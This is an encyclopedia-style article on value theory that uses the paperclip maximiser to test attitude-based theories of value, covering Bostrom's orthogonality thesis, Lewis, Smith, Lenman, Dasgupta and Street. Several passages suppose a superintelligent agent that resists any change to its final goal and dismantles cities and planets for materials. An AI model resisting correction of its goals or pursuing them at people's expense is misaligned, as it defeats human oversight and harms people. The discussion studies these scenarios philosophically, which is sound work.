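# Value theories for non-human optimising agents such as paperclip maximisers

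## The paperclip maximiser and theories that base value on attitudes

Value theory is the part of moral philosophy that studies what is good, what makes it good, and how the different uses of "good" are related. One large family of theories bases value on attitudes, holding that things are valuable because some agents want, like or care about them, or would if they were better informed. Philosophers developed these theories with humans in mind, and humans, despite their differences, mostly want things that other humans can see some point in wanting.

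A paperclip maximiser is an imagined, highly capable agent whose only final goal (the only thing it wants for its own sake) is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. One question for attitude-based theories is whether its wants make paperclips valuable, make them valuable only to it, or count for nothing. Another question is whether the world is better when such an agent comes to know itself better, for instance by learning more exactly what it wants. If self-knowledge is good whoever has it, then the maximiser's self-knowledge is good even though the maximiser cares only about paperclips. If self-knowledge is good only because somebody prizes it, the answer depends on whose prizing counts, which is the first question again.

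### The example and its origin

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to alter that goal. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. According to *Squiggle Maximizer*, a wiki entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned the idea first, on the Extropians mailing list. His message dates from March 2003, a few months before the conference at which Bostrom presented his paper. Since authors write conference papers well in advance, the dates do not show who thought of it first.

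In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine then turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a different failure, in which the builders give the system some other goal but its internal processes converge on one that looks arbitrary to people. The difference matters little for value theory, because the philosophical questions begin once the agent has its goal.

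The choice of paperclips matters. According to LessWrong, they carry little emotional weight and seem to pose little danger. If the agent's only aim were cruelty, our horror at that aim would make it harder to consider the narrower question of whether wanting something can, by itself, give that thing any worth.

The maximiser harms people as a side effect of making paperclips, not out of malice. Yudkowsky usually says that it does not hate you, but it could use your atoms for paperclips. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes this remark in a reply to him. Philosophers stipulate that the maximiser makes no mistake of fact or logic. It may know that humans find its goal pointless, and it may predict their reactions better than they can. Calling its behaviour stupid would be fair only if it were aiming at life, love and variety and failing to achieve them.

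Bostrom contrasts humans, whose drives and ideals compete and who may have no identifiable top goal, with a machine that has an explicit one. Such a machine has little to learn about what it wants, so the second question, about self-knowledge, needs a maximiser that does not fully understand its own goal. It might not have worked out, for example, whether a plastic clip counts, or whether a clip that lasts a second counts for as much as one that lasts a century. Bostrom (2012) suggests in *The Superintelligent Will* that humans let their final goals drift partly because they too do not know precisely what those goals are. An agent that moves towards a more exact or more accurate view of what it values undergoes value refinement, which differs from swapping one final goal for another.

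### Intelligence and final goals

The usual reason for thinking such an agent is possible is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with few exceptions, an agent could in principle have any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He grants that a very unintelligent system could not hold a very complicated goal, and that an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Even if the thesis is true, an agent with a particular goal may be hard to build.

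If David Hume was right about motivation, a paperclip maximiser could come to believe that paperclips are worthless and still keep making them. Hume held that beliefs alone, including beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act; some desire has to be present as well. His account offers a reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would stop making paperclips because it would come to believe they are worthless.

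Bostrom draws support from Hume's view of motivation, but the orthogonality thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them. It might also be arbitrarily intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, or be so alien that it has nothing that works as beliefs and desires do in us. The narrow definition of intelligence also supports the thesis. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's case of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. So someone can accept the orthogonality thesis and also hold that the maximiser is irrational, or that paperclips are objectively worthless.

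The LessWrong entry on the orthogonality thesis separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form holds that at least one possible agent design pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself. To support the strong form, the entry supposes that aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning.

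The same entry uses another idea of Hume's, that no number of statements about what is the case seems to yield a conclusion about what ought to be. On the entry's preferred reading, the maximiser considers only factual questions, such as how many paperclips will exist if it takes a given action. It can take a person apart for materials without disputing that person's worth. However long we watched it, we could learn a good deal about making paperclips, but nothing about whether "make paperclips" is as well justified as "do good". The thesis is therefore no argument for relativism. It does conflict with the view that anyone who understands what is right must, by the nature of rightness, be moved by it, and some philosophers reject the thesis on this or other grounds.

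### Four things that "good" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) sorts ordinary sentences containing "good" into several types, three of which matter here. "It is good that you came" is about what is good simpliciter, or good without qualification, which is the kind of goodness utilitarians want to increase. "It is good for him to talk to her" is about someone's welfare. "That is a good knife" is about goodness of a kind, where the noun supplies the standard, so Jack can be a good thief even if it is not good that he steals. We also need sentences that only report an attitude, namely that someone values something.

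The sentence "Those paperclips are good" may mean that the world is better for containing them, that some being is better off because of them, that they grip paper well, or that someone values them. Each of these could be true while the others are false. For example, clips that barely hold two sheets together would be bad paperclips, but the maximiser would value them as much as any others because it wants as many paperclips as possible.

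Confusing different senses of "good" creates false puzzles. In one, the maximiser thinks paperclips are good, humans think they are next to worthless, and both sides have all the facts, so it seems that either one side is mistaken or there is no truth about goodness. But the first premise is about what the maximiser values and the second is about how much paperclips improve the world, so the two are compatible. They would conflict only if the maximiser also held a view about what improves the world, and nothing in its description requires that. Similarly, a maximiser that is very good at its work gives nobody a reason to be glad that it exists.

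Much of value theory tries to explain one sense of "good" in terms of another. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the agglomerative theory, goodness simpliciter is the sum of what is good for everyone. The maximiser's success would then count only if things can go well or badly for the maximiser. The theory also needs a test for whose good to include, since sitting in the sun can be bad for a tan line, and nobody wants to include the good of tan lines. Paul Ziff and Stephen Finlay instead treat every claim about goodness as relative to some end. "Those paperclips are good" would then be true relative to the maximiser's end and false relative to most of ours, and there would be no further question of whether the paperclips are good. But much moral talk seems to make claims that are not relative to anybody's ends. Finlay thinks he can explain that appearance away, while J.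 L. Mackie accepted it and concluded that such claims are mistaken.

### Attitude-based theories and their rivals

The dispute over attitudes goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. In *How to be a Subjectivist* (2017), David Sobel frames it in general terms as whether things are valuable because we value them or we appropriately value them because they are valuable. Attitude-based theories, which many writers call subjectivist, take the first view. According to David Lewis's version in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), the values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions for valuing.

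It is easy to mistake such a theory for the claim that only desires, or only satisfied desires, are good. Garcia and Green Werkmäster (2018), in *Subjectivism and the Framework of Constitutive Grounds*, guard against this with a comparison from chess, which they take from earlier work by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen. A player who explains why a move is allowed points to the piece and the position on the board. The conventions of chess lie in the background and explain why those features settle the matter. An attitude-based theorist gives attitudes the same background role. Knowledge may be good because it is true and useful, and our favouring it for those features explains why they make it good. (Whether the wanted thing or the satisfying of the want is what is good is a separate dispute among friends of attitudes.)

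On the rival view, value does not depend on attitudes. Paperclips have whatever worth they have, presumably very little, and wanting them does not change it. The maximiser poses no special problem for such a theory, though its defenders still have to explain how anyone finds out what has value and why a fully informed agent might not care about it. Fitting-attitude accounts define the good as what is correctly or appropriately desired. This definition refers to attitudes, but the standard of correctness may be independent of what anyone actually wants. If so, the maximiser's desire could be perfectly coherent and still incorrect.

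Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. On this view, paperclips matter only through the pleasure they bring, and a maximiser that felt nothing would add no value by succeeding. Hedonism is a claim about which things are good, so it can be combined with either answer to Plato's question. John Stuart Mill was committed to valuing knowledge only for what it leads to, so for him a maximiser's better understanding of itself would improve the world only by making somebody happier. G. E. Moore counted knowledge among the things that are good in themselves. On a view like his, the maximiser's self-knowledge could be good in itself, provided that it is the valuable sort of knowledge.

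One reason people adopt attitude-based theories is that they explain why value moves us. Peter Railton, in a passage that Sobel quotes, called it "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might not move that person even when they are rational and aware. Sobel agrees, but he thinks the claim is too contentious to serve as a premise, and he defends a narrower one about matters of taste. If chocolate ice cream is better for me than vanilla, that is because I like it better. This seems right, and it is hard to see what else could make it better. But establishing this for matters of taste falls well short of establishing it for all value.

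The other common reason is economy. Wants and likings are already part of the natural world, so a theory that builds value out of them needs no extra facts in nature. Sobel suspects that philosophers have overrated this argument, and he has a point, because some rival theories, such as Philippa Foot's account of natural goodness, also have a solid claim to be naturalistic. Economy alone therefore doesn't single out attitude-based theories.

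Sobel thinks attitudes are a plausible basis for a person's well-being and reasons for action, but an implausible basis for morality. A subjectivist like Sobel could say that the maximiser has reason to make paperclips without saying that anyone else should help, or that more paperclips make the world better. The maximiser is a much harder case for the bolder theory that anything an agent wants is good simpliciter because the agent wants it.

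Even the modest theory must specify which attitudes count. Sobel counts liking, wanting and loving, but not the belief that something is valuable, and he wants the attitudes to rest on accurate information. Someone who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin does not have good reason to drink it. Philosophers call this correction idealisation. It replaces an agent's actual attitudes with those it would have if it were better informed, more coherent or more reflective. Sobel argues that a theory remains attitude-based only if its idealisation is purely procedural. It may require consistency and true beliefs, but it may not rule out any object of desire in advance. The maximiser poses its strongest challenge here because its goal rests on no false belief, so a purely procedural correction would leave the goal unchanged unless reflection itself changed it.

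A defender of these theories could reply that the maximiser has no attitude of the relevant kind. If it only calculates which action yields the most paperclips, as LessWrong describes it, perhaps nothing it does counts as liking or caring. This reply has some force, but it makes the verdict depend on what valuing is, and a maximiser that did care about paperclips would still raise the problem.

### What the arguments can show

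No experiment bears directly on either question, and the evidence consists of arguments, some much stronger than others. Analysing a definition can establish what a theory implies. For example, changing "what we would value" to "what any agent would value" may change whether the theory counts paperclips as valuable. But the analysis alone cannot show which definition to accept.

Imagined agents count against a theory when it implies a verdict about them that most people find incredible. How strongly they count against it depends on what intuitions are. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argues that a universe tiled with paperclips would contain almost nothing of worth, and also that the standard behind this judgement exists physically in human brains and nowhere else. Even the wish for a future full of strange and varied minds is, he points out, a human wish. On this view, an intuition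 about a case reflects what the person having it values. Someone who believes that value is independent of attitudes will treat the same intuition as evidence about that independent value. The intuition cannot settle which view is right, because they disagree about what it is evidence of. Sobel raises the more practical doubt that people rarely think hard about what life would be like for an agent with wildly unfamiliar concerns.

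Arguments about reflection rest partly on claims about how minds work, so findings about actual minds could in principle strengthen or weaken them. Once we have decided what kind of being can benefit, we can use welfare theory to judge whether satisfying the maximiser's goal benefits anyone. Thought experiments on self-knowledge compare lives that differ only in how well someone knows herself, but such lives are hard to construct because people who know themselves better usually act differently. In decision theory, the formal study of choice, we can prove results and calculate how much an agent gains, measured by its own goals, from learning more before it acts. A maximiser's gain is measured in paperclips, and the calculation doesn't show whether more paperclips make anything better.

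## What definitions of value in terms of our attitudes say about the maximiser

### Lewis's definition

Whether an attitude-based theory makes paperclips valuable depends on details of its definition that rarely matter when everyone concerned is human. Lewis defined a value as anything of the right category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To spell out the details, he asked what attitude valuing is, what the right category is, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily or only contingently.

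Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. A person values peace and quiet if she wants to be someone who wants it. Lewis didn't treat valuing as the belief that something is valuable, because that would make his definition of value circular, and he wanted one that mentions only psychological facts. He didn't equate valuing with plain desire either, because that would be too broad. An addict may crave a drug-induced daze and wish he didn't, and it would be odd to say that he values the daze.

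The right category is anything a desire can be about. Lewis thought many desires are about oneself. For example, two people who each want to stand by their own friends want the same thing, to be loyal, even if they have no friends in common. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, notes that Lewis called our moral aims "egocentric" in a broad sense that covers concern for one's family, country or planet. The maximiser's goal is not egocentric, because the maximiser wants paperclips to exist whoever makes them. Lewis's category includes both kinds of goal, so it gives no reason to exclude paperclips.

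Lewis held that conditions are ideal for valuing something when a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. She pictures in detail what it would be like for the thing to come about, and then notices whether she wants to want it. Information alone is not enough, since somebody can know every fact about monastic life without having imagined living it. People who have never pictured a thing properly can be wrong about whether it is a value, so the theory does not make every opinion about value true. The maximiser seems well placed to meet Lewis's condition, since it can picture a galaxy of paperclips in whatever detail we ask for, and such a galaxy has little in it that is hard to imagine.

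Lewis used "we" to mean the speaker and people disposed to value the same things as her. The size of that group is a matter of fact, which he did not claim to know. If all humans would value the same things after fully imagining them, the group includes every human, and value is the same for all human speakers. Otherwise, value varies with the speaker.

Lewis took the definition to be true by virtue of what "value" means, even though nobody finds it obvious. The worry is that cruelty would have been a value if we had been disposed to value it. Lewis denied that his theory quite implies this, but he admitted that it comes "too close for comfort". One could write our actual dispositions into the definition, so that the attitudes of imaginary, crueller versions of us don't matter, but Lewis thought this makes the worry harder to express without removing it. He conceded that, strictly speaking,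 nothing meets every condition people place on values, but held that what we are disposed to value comes close enough to deserve the name.

### Does the maximiser value anything?

Defining valuing as desiring to desire gives odd results for the maximiser. It wants to go on wanting paperclips, because a later version that wanted something else would make fewer of them. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that the maximiser values paperclips. Now suppose a trader offers to produce ten times as many paperclips as the maximiser ever could, provided that the maximiser first alters itself to want staples instead. A maximiser that trusts the trader will want to want staples. On the same literal reading, it now values staples and no longer values paperclips, although it accepts the deal only to get more paperclips.

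The obvious repair is to count only those desires to desire that an agent has for their own sake. Humans need the repair too, since a large enough bribe could make anyone want to want something they see no value in. But the maximiser then values nothing, because it cares about its own desires only as means to getting more paperclips. It resembles Lewis's addict, who desires a drug he does not value, except that the maximiser does not regret its desire.

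A defender of Lewis can't dismiss the maximiser's wants as irrelevant to what is valuable just because it doesn't value anything. Small children and animals also want things without wanting to want them, and few people think that their wants count for less because of this. A slightly different agent would also pass Lewis's test. If we give the maximiser one more final goal, to be an agent that wants paperclips, it will want to want them for the sake of being that kind of agent. This "devoted maximiser" behaves almost exactly like the original, though it demands more from the trader, and its extra desire doesn't make a paperclip any more worth having. It is therefore the better test of what "we" should mean.

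### Four readings of "we"

Suppose a human and the devoted maximiser each say "Paperclips are valuable", meaning valuable for their own sake. Suppose also that humans who imagined a universe of paperclips as fully as possible would not value it, but that the maximiser still would. Whether the sentence is true then depends on whose dispositions "we" refers to in the definition. Whether reasoning would change such an agent is a separate dispute.

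| Who "we" are | When a human says it | When the devoted maximiser says it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rational agents | False | False | One agent that holds out deprives everything else of value too |
| The speaker and those like her | False | True | The two speakers no longer contradict each other |
| The agent under assessment | True of the maximiser, false of humans | True of the maximiser, false of humans | Nobody can use the sentence to criticise the maximiser's goal |
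| Humans as they actually are | False | False | The standard looks parochial |

For the original maximiser, which values nothing in the repaired sense, every "true" in the table becomes "false".

### All rational agents

If something is a value only when every member of a group would value it, adding members can remove values but cannot add any. If the group includes both humans and the devoted maximiser, nothing is a value, because the maximiser would not value friendship, knowledge or justice, and the humans would not value paperclips. If the group is "all rational agents", the maximiser need not exist, since the phrase presumably covers possible agents. This reading will appeal only to someone who expects fully rational agents to agree in the end.

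Michael Smith, who took part in the 1989 symposium with Lewis, argued that our moral thinking presupposes such agreement. He was writing about rightness, but he thought a theory of rightness should be derived from a theory of value. When one person says that an act is morally worthwhile and another denies it, we conclude that at least one of them is mistaken, and we ask for reasons. If they disagree about whether Turner was a better painter than Pollock, we can put the difference down to taste. Smith inferred that in morality we look for reasons that would convince rational creatures as such, and that we keep looking as long as we can imagine one rational creature we cannot convince. The devoted maximiser appears to be such a creature.

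Smith was answering Philippa Foot, who had asked why moral people should not regard themselves as volunteers who simply love liberty and justice. Foot observed that the people of Leningrad defended their besieged city without worrying that only a contingent loyalty held them together. Smith replied that loving a city differs from caring about justice. A citizen can explain why she loves Leningrad and not Berlin just by saying that she grew up there, and it would be absurd for her to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. If our concern for justice had no better support, it would be just as absurd to disapprove of a wholly selfish person. We could dislike him but not think he had made a mistake. Smith concluded that, since we do think he has made a mistake, we conceive of moral requirements as requirements of reason.

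Smith's argument is about our concept, and he allowed that nothing in the world may fit it. In that case all our claims about moral requirements would be mistaken, as Mackie thought. Smith can avoid that outcome only if the devoted maximiser is not fully rational. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not rule this out, because it is about skill rather than rationality, but Smith would still have to explain what the maximiser is getting wrong.

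Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, argued that such an account will be hard to give. Daleks, aliens in the television series *Doctor Who*, want above all to conquer territory and exterminate everyone else, and they are resourceful, logical and superb at chess. If "rational" means little more than consistent, daleks are rational, and no argument from consistency alone will lead them to morality. If a rational agent must already care about the right things, then the claim that rational agents agree about morality is true but uninteresting. The same dilemma applies to the maximiser.

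Lenman also denied that our values need support of this kind. Romeo has no reason to prefer girls to boys, or Juliet to other girls, and telling him so would not make him love her any less. Smith could object that Romeo does not think everyone else ought to love Juliet, whereas people who care about justice do think others should care about it. Lenman answered that some of our attitudes extend to cases where we lack them. I wouldn't mind if a medicine made me lose my taste for Coca-Cola, but I would mind a great deal if it made me willing to betray my friends, because by my present standards I would become contemptible. I can therefore condemn those who do not share my attitude, including my future self, without assuming that reasoning would change their minds.

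Smith later argued more briefly that if two people disagree about what is right, at most one of them is correct, so we can fault the other from the standpoint of reason and therefore expect rational agents to converge. Lenman thought this inference was hasty. Some philosophers hold that a claim can be true or false as long as it has the grammar of an assertion and answers to some standards of use. On that view, a false moral claim need not involve any failure of reason. Others require more, but then disagreement alone does not show that moral claims meet the requirements, because we plainly disagree with daleks about what should be done, whatever we decide about truth.

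Lenman's most troubling point is that convergence might go the wrong way. If all rational agents would end up with the same values, some of them must change their values a great deal, and convergence alone doesn't guarantee that it would be the daleks rather than us. If ideal reasoning led everybody to value paperclips, then on the reading that refers to all rational agents, paperclips would be valuable and our horror at them would be a mistake. Lenman expected that we would lose interest in what reason requires before we gave up our values, and he took this as evidence that our values never rested on it. That is a claim about how we would react, and Smith could reply that we would be reacting out of stubbornness. Still, the possibility makes convergence seem a weaker protection against the maximiser than it did at first.

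### The speaker and those like her

On Lewis's own reading, the human's sentence is false and the devoted maximiser's is true. In Nolan's summary of Lewis's view, what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes. This reading preserves the link between value and motivation, one of the main attractions of attitude-based theories, because each speaker would want to want whatever she correctly calls valuable.

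The drawback is that the speakers seem to talk past each other. When I say "I am hungry" and you say "I am not", we do not disagree. If "valuable" works similarly, the human who denies that paperclips are valuable does not contradict the maximiser that says they are. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, examines this problem for what he calls indexical relativism, on which the content of a problematic expression depends partly on the context in which someone uses it. He argues that the two theories people are tempted to adopt instead also fail to solve it.

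For the maximiser, the loss may be smaller than it looks. A human and a maximiser whose claims about value are compatible still want incompatible futures, and the compatibility of their claims will not lead the maximiser to spare a city. Lenman makes a related point about an art gallery that can afford either a Turner or a Pollock. Two trustees with different tastes may have no hope of settling the matter by reasoning, but they still disagree about which to buy. The difficulty is greater among humans, because when people argue about whether fame is worth having, they seem to disagree about fame itself as well as about what to do.

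The reading also needs a rule for who counts as like the speaker. If the group includes only people who share all her dispositions, they will always agree, but she may be the only member. If it includes all humans, one unusual person can remove values from the list, as the maximiser did when the group was all rational agents. Between these extremes, a wider group tends to have more disagreement and so leave fewer values on the list.

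Relativists have tried to avoid this trade-off. Egan (2021), in *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, says that several such views are motivated by the thought that a subject can be less than fully objective without everybody being wrong about it, and that what it is correct to think about it can differ between people or times. In his own version of the dispositional theory, the sentence "Paperclips are valuable" has the same content for every speaker. To accept that content is to take oneself to have the property of being disposed to value paperclips under ideal conditions, so the devoted maximiser is right to accept it and the human is right to reject it.

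Egan's version keeps a common subject matter, and one dissenter no longer deprives everyone of values. It works well for two humans with the same dispositions. If one accepts what the other rejects, one of them has made a mistake, so they have something to argue about. Arguing with the maximiser is pointless, because each side already has the view that is correct for it. Lenman says much the same about lecturing daleks, who would not be interested in what we said even though it would be true by our standards. But Egan's account does not supply what Smith wanted, a sense in which the maximiser is wrong.

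### The agent under assessment

The "we" in these definitions could also refer to whoever is being assessed. When a human asks whether the devoted maximiser did something valuable in turning a steelworks into a paperclip factory, the answer depends on the maximiser's dispositions, so it is yes. When the maximiser asks the same question about a human who did it by accident, the answer depends on the human's dispositions, so it is no. Humans and the maximiser would agree in both cases because the truth of a value claim does not depend on who makes it. If nobody is being assessed, the claim is incomplete, much like "It is two o'clock" with no place specified.

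This is a natural way to understand claims about what an agent has reason to do. We can see that Iago has a reason to plot against Othello, whom he hates, without endorsing the plot. Lenman uses the case to show that recognising a reason differs from approving of it. He adds that believing scalp-hunting to be good supports taking one's visitors on a scalp-hunting trip, just as a false belief in arithmetic supports further false beliefs. We can accept the inference while rejecting the belief it starts from.

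A problem with the reading as an account of unqualified value is that a human who watches the maximiser dismantle a city would have to agree that what it produces is valuable, and would need some other word for what is wrong. The reading seems plausible mainly because people easily confuse "valuable" with "valuable to the maximiser", which only describes the maximiser's attitude.

### Humans as they actually are

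On the remaining reading, "we" means humans with the dispositions they actually have. "Paperclips are valuable" is then false whether a human or the maximiser says it, provided the maximiser means by "valuable" what we mean. It would stay false even if everyone took a pill tomorrow that made them love paperclips. This reading fits how people talk about other societies and other times. Lenman points out that someone can call another planet's social arrangements unjust even though nobody there minds them and her own concern for justice came from her upbringing.

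Yudkowsky's account of "right", set out in a series of essays in 2008, belongs to this family. He compares two calculators. One answers "What is two plus three?" and is wrong if it displays six. The other answers "What do I display when someone presses these keys?" and is correct whatever it displays. On his view, "right" works like the first calculator's question. It names a fixed and very complicated computation that human values carry out, not "whatever the speaker wants". If a pill made us enjoy murder, we would start computing something else, and murder would still not be right.

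A maximiser carries out a different computation from ours. It can work out which actions are right, just as we can work out which would yield the most paperclips, but knowing the answer doesn't motivate either of us to act on it. Yudkowsky can therefore say without contradiction that the maximiser makes no mistake in dismantling a city, and that dismantling it is wrong by the standard that "right" names. He has to assume that humans share nearly all of the computation. If two people's values differ deeply, "right" names a different thing for each of them, and Yudkowsky's account becomes the same as Lewis's.

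In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky extends his verdict on a universe of paperclips to any future not shaped by human values in full detail. He argues that what we care about has many parts, and that losing even one can ruin the result. A powerful agent that had almost all our values but lacked our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. By our standard, most of the value would be lost. A maximiser has none of our values, so the claim applies to it even more clearly.

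Commenters on the essay objected that the aliens in Yudkowsky's own fiction matter morally, although human values did not shape them. This is a fair objection to the wording of his claim, because human values may be the standard by which we judge a future without being the cause of what is good in it. People commonly care whether strangers suffer, including strangers quite unlike themselves, so an alien civilisation could contain a great deal that humans would value if they imagined it fully. Yudkowsky can accept this and reply that such overlap would be rare among possible minds, but that is a claim about likelihood, which the definition of "right" doesn't establish. The objection also gives little reason to value the maximiser's paperclips, because they have no lives that could go well or badly.

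### The charge of parochialism

One objection to fixing the standard in this way is that the choice of humans is arbitrary. A devoted maximiser could do the same and define "valuable" by the dispositions that paperclip maximisers actually have. It could then say that paperclips would be valuable even if someone altered every maximiser to love staples. Smith raised a version of this objection about a single person. Suppose I care about justice and would dislike a version of myself who cared only for himself. In another possible world, that version of me dislikes the person I actually am. Smith thought that each attitude looks peculiar beside the other, and that making mine cover more cases doesn't make it less arbitrary. Lenman replied that any outlook seems strange from far enough away, and that this is no reason to give it up.

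The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta illustrates the problem with an invented term. We say that a being has moral status when its interests count morally. Another community might lack this concept and organise its life around "shmoral status", which things have on different grounds. A community of maximisers, for example, might grant shmoral status to paperclips alone. Humans would then have moral status but not shmoral status, and paperclips the reverse. Both communities could accept all of this, so the fact that humans have moral status does not show that moral status is the standard we should use. Dasgupta argues that we have to choose between standards. He contrasts a parochial ethics, which relies on the standard we happen to have, with a cosmopolitan one, which would not take that standard for granted.

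One reply is that a standard can originate with one group and still protect others. Human values may require us to protect aliens, animals and future minds that resemble nothing on Earth. This answers the charge that such an ethics is selfish or narrow-minded, but it doesn't solve Dasgupta's problem, because the maximisers' standard could be just as broad in its concern for paperclips.

Another reply is that nobody can choose between standards without using one. When we ask which standard we ought to use, we mean "ought" in our own sense, so our standard determines the answer. This explains why the problem need not stop anyone from acting. But the devoted maximiser can make the same reply with its own word and reach the opposite answer, so the reply favours neither side.

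Sharon Street, who has also tested attitude-based theories with coherent eccentrics, argued that some realvist theories face the same difficulty, although realists believe that value does not depend on anyone's attitudes. She was criticising realists such as Richard Boyd, who holds that moral words refer to natural properties much as scientific words do. Street observed that another community's word "good" could have referred to a different property, and that no standard independent of both communities' attitudes would show whose use was better. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane, 2026) sets out Timothy Williamson's answer. Williamson says that the two communities do not disagree, but that each can still state truths that hold independently of anybody's mind. On his view, our attitudes help to determine which property our word refers to, but they do not make a given act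 have that property.

Williamson adds that one community's distinction may be more natural than the other's, meaning that it follows real divisions in the world more closely. The communities would then be like two groups of scientists with different basic vocabularies, one of which describes nature better. If Yudkowsky is right, human values are enormously complicated, while the maximiser's standard, "more paperclips", is fairly simple. Neither comes close to fundamental physics in simplicity or naturalness, but humans should not expect their values to do better than the maximiser's standard on either measure.

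Clarke-Doane accepts Williamson's answer as far as it goes but argues that it misses the practical difficulty. The other community has its own counterpart to "ought", "ought-twin", which often applies to the opposite action. Even if we knew everything about what we ought to do and what we ought-twin to do, and knew that we ought to stop the maximiser but ought-twin to help it, we would still have to decide whether to stop it or help it. Clarke-Doane compares this to the gap that Hume and Moore saw between describing something and calling it good, except that his gap lies between knowing what we ought to do and settling what to do. It would remain even if every community used "ought" for the same property, because facts about what words refer to cannot settle whether to save a city.

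Clarke-Doane considers whether naturalness could close the gap, using an example from Matti Eklund. Suppose that two communities have different words for "tasty", and that one word picks out a more basic property because its users like food containing a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that those people have better taste in food. Someone who replies that we ought to follow natural standards is using "ought" again, and the other community can say that it ought-twin to follow standards that are natural-twin. A realist might also deny that the rival property exists, but Clarke-Doane answers that we would still have to decide whether to act on the remaining one.

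The strongest reply denies that there is a gap between knowing what one ought to do and settling what to do, because it holds that they are the same thing. Clarke-Doane asks what "settling" means. If it names another factual relation, the other community has its own counterpart, settling-twin, and the question of what to do remains open. If it expresses a commitment to act, the commitment answers the question, rather than the knowledge. He concludes that only those who deny that judgements about what to do state facts can avoid the problem. On their view, deliberation ends in an intention, and since a person cannot stop the maximiser and help it at once, forming one intention excludes the other.

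If this argument works, it also applies to Lewis, although Clarke-Doane aims it at Williamson. Lewis reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, and a fact about what humans would want to want, like any other fact, leaves us to decide what to do. A defender of Lewis might reply that these facts concern our own desires and so are already linked to what moves us. That is true, and may be why the choice between moral status and shmoral status rarely troubles anyone. But Clarke-Doane says his question concerns deliberation, not motivation, and a person can ask whether to act on a desire she has.

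He also doubts that we need knowledge of value to settle what to do. A bystander deciding to rescue a drowning child needs to know that the child is drowning and that she can reach him, but not that rescuing him would be good. If so, someone standing between a maximiser and a city may not have to work out who "we" are before she acts. She needs to know what the machine is about to do and to care what happens to the people in the city.

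## Thought experiments about coherent agents with alien goals

### Street's ideally coherent eccentrics

Deciding to stop the maximiser leaves open whether it has any reason to give up its goal. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Sharon Street examined agents she called ideally coherent eccentrics, who have bizarre or repugnant aims but make no mistakes of fact or logic. One counts blades of grass and another clasps his hands. A third, taken from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. Street accepted that if such agents really are coherent, they have reason to pursue their ends.

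A fully coherent Caligula would have to differ greatly from the historical emperor, who presumably also wanted safety, luxury and admiration, and might have cared about them more than cruelty. The coherent Caligula wants such things only as means to causing pain. He would hand over his throne to a crueller successor, and he would prefer a hidden method of causing pain to a visible one if it hurt more people. He also cannot think that his victims deserve their pain or hardly feel it, because his aim might then rest on a mistake. This makes him so unlike a human tyrant that our judgements about human tyrants are a poor guide to him. The paperclip maximiser needs less adjustment, since nobody expects it to have a human's other concerns.

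No one has shown that these descriptions contain a contradiction, but imagining them can establish at most that they are consistent. Whether an agent with Caligula's aim could exist, and keep that aim through years of thought, depends on how minds work. Caligula's consistency also doesn't give anyone else a reason to care about his aim.

Street's title refers to a man imagined by Parfit who has no concern for future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain next Wednesday, although he knows exactly how much each will hurt and that the calendar is only a convention. Parfit used this case to argue against attitude-based theories, which hold that our reasons come from what we want. These theories imply that the man has good reason to choose the agony, and Parfit thought he obviously does not.

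Street replied by asking what such a man would be like, and the philosopher Richard Chappell describes her answer in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). If the man stops being indifferent at midnight, when Tuesday begins, he will try to cancel the operation, while his earlier self will have tried to make sure that he can't. He is then almost like two people in conflict, and what seems wrong may be what one does to the other. If he instead stays indifferent all through Tuesday, he is the character Street calls Indy. Indy goes through a regular psychological cycle, perhaps because of an odd evolutionary history, and on Tuesdays he is as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk on hot coals. Since he doesn't suffer from pain then as we would, it seems sensible for him to have the operation on a Tuesday.

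Chappell objects that Indy doesn't care about Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. To test the original idea, Chappell imagines offering him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session would switch off his detachment, perhaps by making him believe it was Wednesday, and cause intense suffering. The Wednesday session would cause only moderate suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is not indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

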